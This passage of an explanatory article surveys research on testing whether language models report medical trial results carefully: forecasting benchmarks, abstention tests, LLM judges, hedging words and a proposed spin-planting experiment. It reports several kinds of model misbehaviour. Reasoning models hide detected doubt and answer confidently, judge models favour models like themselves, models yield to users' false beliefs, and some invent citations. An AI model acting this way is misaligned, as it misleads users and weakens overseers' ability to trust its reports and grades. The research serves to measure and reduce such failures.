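Clinical trials provide a similar test in medicine, as long as the model has not already seen the results. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *CT Open*, found it surprisingly difficult to exclude trials whose results a model could already have seen. Registries may post results years late, while a conference poster or a company's accounts may reveal them early. The researchers used two language models, a search engine and medical databases to look for any trace of a result before a cutoff date, and dropped every trial for which they found one. They then manually checked 50 of the remaining trials and found 49 clean and one doubtful because of a blurry photograph of a poster on LinkedIn.

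The table shows results for the 240 trials in the later of the two test sets, which had a cutoff of 31 August 2025. The neural network is simple and learned from features of past trials, such as their size and phase. The scores are balanced accuracy, which gives each possible answer equal weight.

| Question | Guessing | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was the treatment significantly better? | 50% | 73.7% | 73.7% | 67.6% |
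| Did the trial meet its endpoint? | 50% | 58.2% | 57.9% | 67.8% |
| Was it better, worse or no different? | 33% | 64.5% | 49.6% | 85.9% |

The language models did better on the first question, which made up 77% of the test, and worse on the other two. The last row covers only about 50 questions. These models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

Wang and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.5 on trials that had reported results before its training data ended. It was right about endpoints 80% of the time on those trials and 58% on the later ones. GPT-5's accuracy fell almost as far, from 78% to 58%, so most of the drop probably came from harder questions. Opus was 2.6 points ahead of GPT-5 on the earlier trials and 0.4 points behind on the later ones, so remembered results may have added about 3 points to its accuracy on the earlier trials.

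Comparing a model's performance before and after its cutoff is still a useful check. *Did the Model Forecast It, or Already Know It?* (2026) did this for models that ranked possible targets for new drugs, using a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score fell by only 0.007 after the cutoff (the 95% confidence interval for the change was −0.035 to 0.021), so the models were probably not relying much on memory.

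Accuracy doesn't show whether a model is careful, because a model that forecasts poorly can still report its uncertainty accurately. The tester should ask for a probability and calculate a Brier score. The question's wording also matters. *CT Open* asks whether a result will be statistically significant, but a large trial of a weak drug can reach significance when a small trial of a good drug doesn't.

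### Knowing when to say "unknown"

Abstention tests measure whether a model declines to answer questions it can't answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets with answerable ones. In one unanswerable question, a user gives a drug's dose per kilogram and asks how much to give a dog, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. The benchmark measures the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains and the share of its abstentions that are justified, so a model that always abstained would not score well on both.

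The models of 2024 and early 2025 rarely refused without good reason but answered many questions they should have declined. Larger models did hardly any better. Extra training in reasoning reduced correct abstention by an average of 24%, and some of these models expressed doubt while reasoning but then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models had internal signs that a problem was unsolvable but did not tell the user.

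Models still often choose a wrong answer to a medical question when they could decline to. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) removed the correct answer from clinical questions and offered "insufficient information" as an option. The best model, GPT-4o, chose it only 38% of the time. In *CLEAR* (2026), GPT-5.2 rejected the wrong answers more than half the time when the option for doing so amounted to "none of these", but only 25% of the time when it read "I don't know". How careful a model appears can therefore depend on how that option is worded, so testers should use several versions of each question.

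More abstention is not always better. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) found that physicians abstained more often as questions became harder, but models did not do so consistently. It concludes that models should defer on the cases they are likely to get wrong and answer the rest.

Which newer model does best depends on the score used. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests models on factual questions from 42 topics, including health and law. It gives a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives nothing for declining. In the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 answered the most questions correctly (68%), Gemini 4 Argon was the least likely to give a wrong answer when it didn't give a right one (4%), and Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net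 score (54 out of 100).

These figures imply that Claude Fable 5.1, with a net score of 46, answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon was right about 59% of the time and wrong about 5%. If the penalty for a wrong answer were 3 points instead of 1, Gemini 4 Carbon would score about 45 and Claude Fable 5.1 about 2. With no penalty, Claude Fable 5.1 would score higher. A developer should therefore set the penalty according to how much harm a wrong claim could do, before looking at the results.

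### When the judge is another model

Testing thousands of conclusions would probably require a language model to grade them, and a model may grade writing like its own too highly. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* tested nine judge models on answers from 39 models, without giving the judges an answer key. It measured how alike two models were with a version of kappa, which measures how much raters agree beyond chance. In this version, chance agreement is how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would be expected to agree. Observed agreement uses the probability each model gives to every option, and two models that make different mistakes count as disagreeing.

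Models used as judges gave higher scores to models that were more like themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. Some of the higher scores were deserved, because the better models were also more like the judges. But after the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Llama was 10 points more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions.

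This bias could make a model look more careful than people when it isn't. Suppose the model and human authors both overclaim in 40% of their conclusions, and the judge wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. If the judge catches 90% of the authors' overclaims but only 70% of the model's, it will flag 42% of the authors' conclusions and 34% of the model's, so the model will seem 8 points better.

Adding more judges helps less than one might expect, because they make many of the same mistakes. If the errors of *n* judges have an average correlation of ρ, the panel provides about as much information as this many independent judges:

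n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, so the ten were worth about 3.5 independent ones. In up to 28% of their comparisons, one system seemed significantly better only if they ignored the shared errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a correlation of 0.39, so its nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong together on 5.1% of the items, which would almost never happen with independent judges. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be worth fewer than three independent ones.

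A different kind of program may not solve the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised marking models and found that the two kinds tended to make errors on the same items. *Great Models Think Alike* found evidence that the most capable models up to early 2025 had grown more alike in their mistakes, so relying on stronger judges later may not help either.

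Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure each judge's accuracy and find the errors that judges share. For medical conclusions, people would have to label these examples using the full results and the registry. The set would need to include conclusions by both human authors and the model under test, so that the tester could detect whether a judge was more lenient with the model.

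### Why hedging words are a poor guide

Words such as "may" and "perhaps" reveal little about what a model knows, although counting them would avoid the need for a judge. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested whether models at least use these words consistently. They estimated a model's confidence in a sentence by asking the question again several times and counting how often the new answers contradicted the sentence. They then calculated the average confidence in sentences containing each hedging phrase, for 13 models and 11 sets of questions.

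If a model used "it is likely" consistently, its average confidence when using the phrase on one set of questions would predict its confidence when using it on another. For GPT-5, the typical error in this prediction was 0.11 on the same kind of question and 0.26 on other kinds. Gemini 3.1 Pro was more consistent, with errors of 0.08 and 0.12.

Most models ranked the phrases in a similar order across tasks, but much of this similarity came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. Without the unhedged sentences, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3 32B. A hedge from that model may therefore indicate some doubt, but the choice between "probably" and "possibly" adds little information about how much.

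*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (Mason and Anand, 2026) tested whether invented answers can be detected from the text alone. Four small open models answered 200 questions, half of them about things that don't exist or that nobody could know. No feature of the text, including length and hedging, scored above 0.70, where 0.5 is guessing. Stated confidence scored between 0.28 and 0.36, so it tended to be higher for invented answers. The spread of the probabilities the model gave to possible next words did better, at 0.76, but it was misleading for citations because the models invented them fluently.

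Earlier experiments found that hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones, so stated doubt can be informative. Mason and Anand chose questions likely to elicit plausible but made-up answers, and they tested only models with up to 8 billion parameters.

They also proved that, under certain assumptions, the text alone can't show whether a model should answer or abstain. In one of their examples, the model is asked what a Dr Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded. It should answer if the study exists and abstain if it doesn't. But a model that sees only the question must behave the same way in both cases, and a supervisor who can't look the study up can't reward the right choice. The proof doesn't apply when the tester has the evidence. For a trial summary, the tester can compare the claim with the trial's confidence interval and ignore how confident the sentence sounds.

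### Ordinary requests, pressure and other fields

Most people who ask a model about a treatment do not ask it to look for spin. Spin influenced Yun and colleagues' models much less when the prompt told them to look for it, and Kirichenko and colleagues found that a well-designed system prompt increased correct abstention. A test that always includes a request for care will therefore overestimate how careful the model is in ordinary use. The tester should give the model the same trial with a plain request and with a request for care, and report both results.

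A test of medical claims should also include users who push for stronger claims and users who push for weaker ones. Ibrahim and colleagues found that warm models made more errors when users mentioned a false belief. In the test, a patient could hope that fulvestrant is better than anastrozole, a press officer could want a stronger headline, and a third user could insist that a well-supported drug is useless. The tone of the answer may change with what the user wants, but the strength of the claim should not, because the evidence is the same.

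A model could also learn rules about medical abstracts without becoming more careful in general. A tester could check for this by using James and colleagues' collection of machine learning papers. Economics journals often publish the data and code behind an article. *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* (Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro, 2026) describes using a language model to rerun the calculations in 4,452 such packages. The model flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices. Many of these may be minor, and a calculation error is not an overclaim. But a tester can compare a claim with the recalculated figures instead of relying on the authors' account.

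### An experiment that could settle the question

Even a perfect test of a finished model can't show which part of its training made it careful. A controlled experiment could, by planting a known amount of spin, much as Krestnikov planted false rules in mathematics problems:

1. Invent several thousand drugs, choose each one's true effect, and simulate a trial of it. Some drugs should work well and others not at all.
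2. Write a report of each trial with accurate results. Make four versions of the corpus in which 0%, 30%, 60% or 90% of the null trials have a spun conclusion, and keep everything else the same.
3. Train identical models on each version, with three training runs for each to show how much the results vary by chance.
4. Give each model one treatment: filtering, rewriting, labels, critiques, step rewards, confidence rewards or none. Give all the models the same basic training in following instructions.
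5. Ask every model to write conclusions for new simulated trials, and to state the probability that each drug works.

Running each of the seven treatments three times on each of the four corpora would produce 84 models. The developer would need to pretrain only 48 of them, because training with critiques or rewards can start from copies of the untreated models.

The experimenter would know both the interval and the drug's true effect, so the wording and the stated probability would each have a correct answer. The human-text baseline would also be exact, since it is the share of spun conclusions in the corpus. The results could follow several patterns:

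| What the models do as spin in the corpus increases | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Spin at the same rate as the corpus | They imitate the average text |
| Spin less than the corpus when it is below half, and more when it is above half | They favour the most common wording |
| Rarely overclaim, but also hedge supported claims | The treatment taught general caution |
| Rarely overclaim, and state supported claims plainly | The treatment taught discrimination |

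To test the most demanding goal, the experimenter could make one kind of spin universal. For example, every report with a favourable subgroup could emphasise it. Neither the corpus nor the later training would contain a careful example or any criticism of the practice. A model that avoided this spin would have had to work out from general principles that the emphasis was misleading.

The planted spin should also depend on the results in the same way real spin does, because models in Krestnikov's experiments filtered out random errors better than predictable ones. If the experimenter scattered spin at random, every treatment might look better than it would on real abstracts.

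A test with small models and imaginary drugs may also be easier than one with real medicine, so the best treatment would need to be tested again on a large model. That model could write conclusions for real trials whose results became public after its training, and raters could compare them with the authors' conclusions without knowing who wrote which. The raters would need about 390 trials with null results to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in spin from 58% to 48%, or somewhat fewer because the model and the authors would describe the same trials. *CT Open*'s two test sets together contain 554 trials, and only some of those had null results, so the raters would probably have to collect trials for a year or more.
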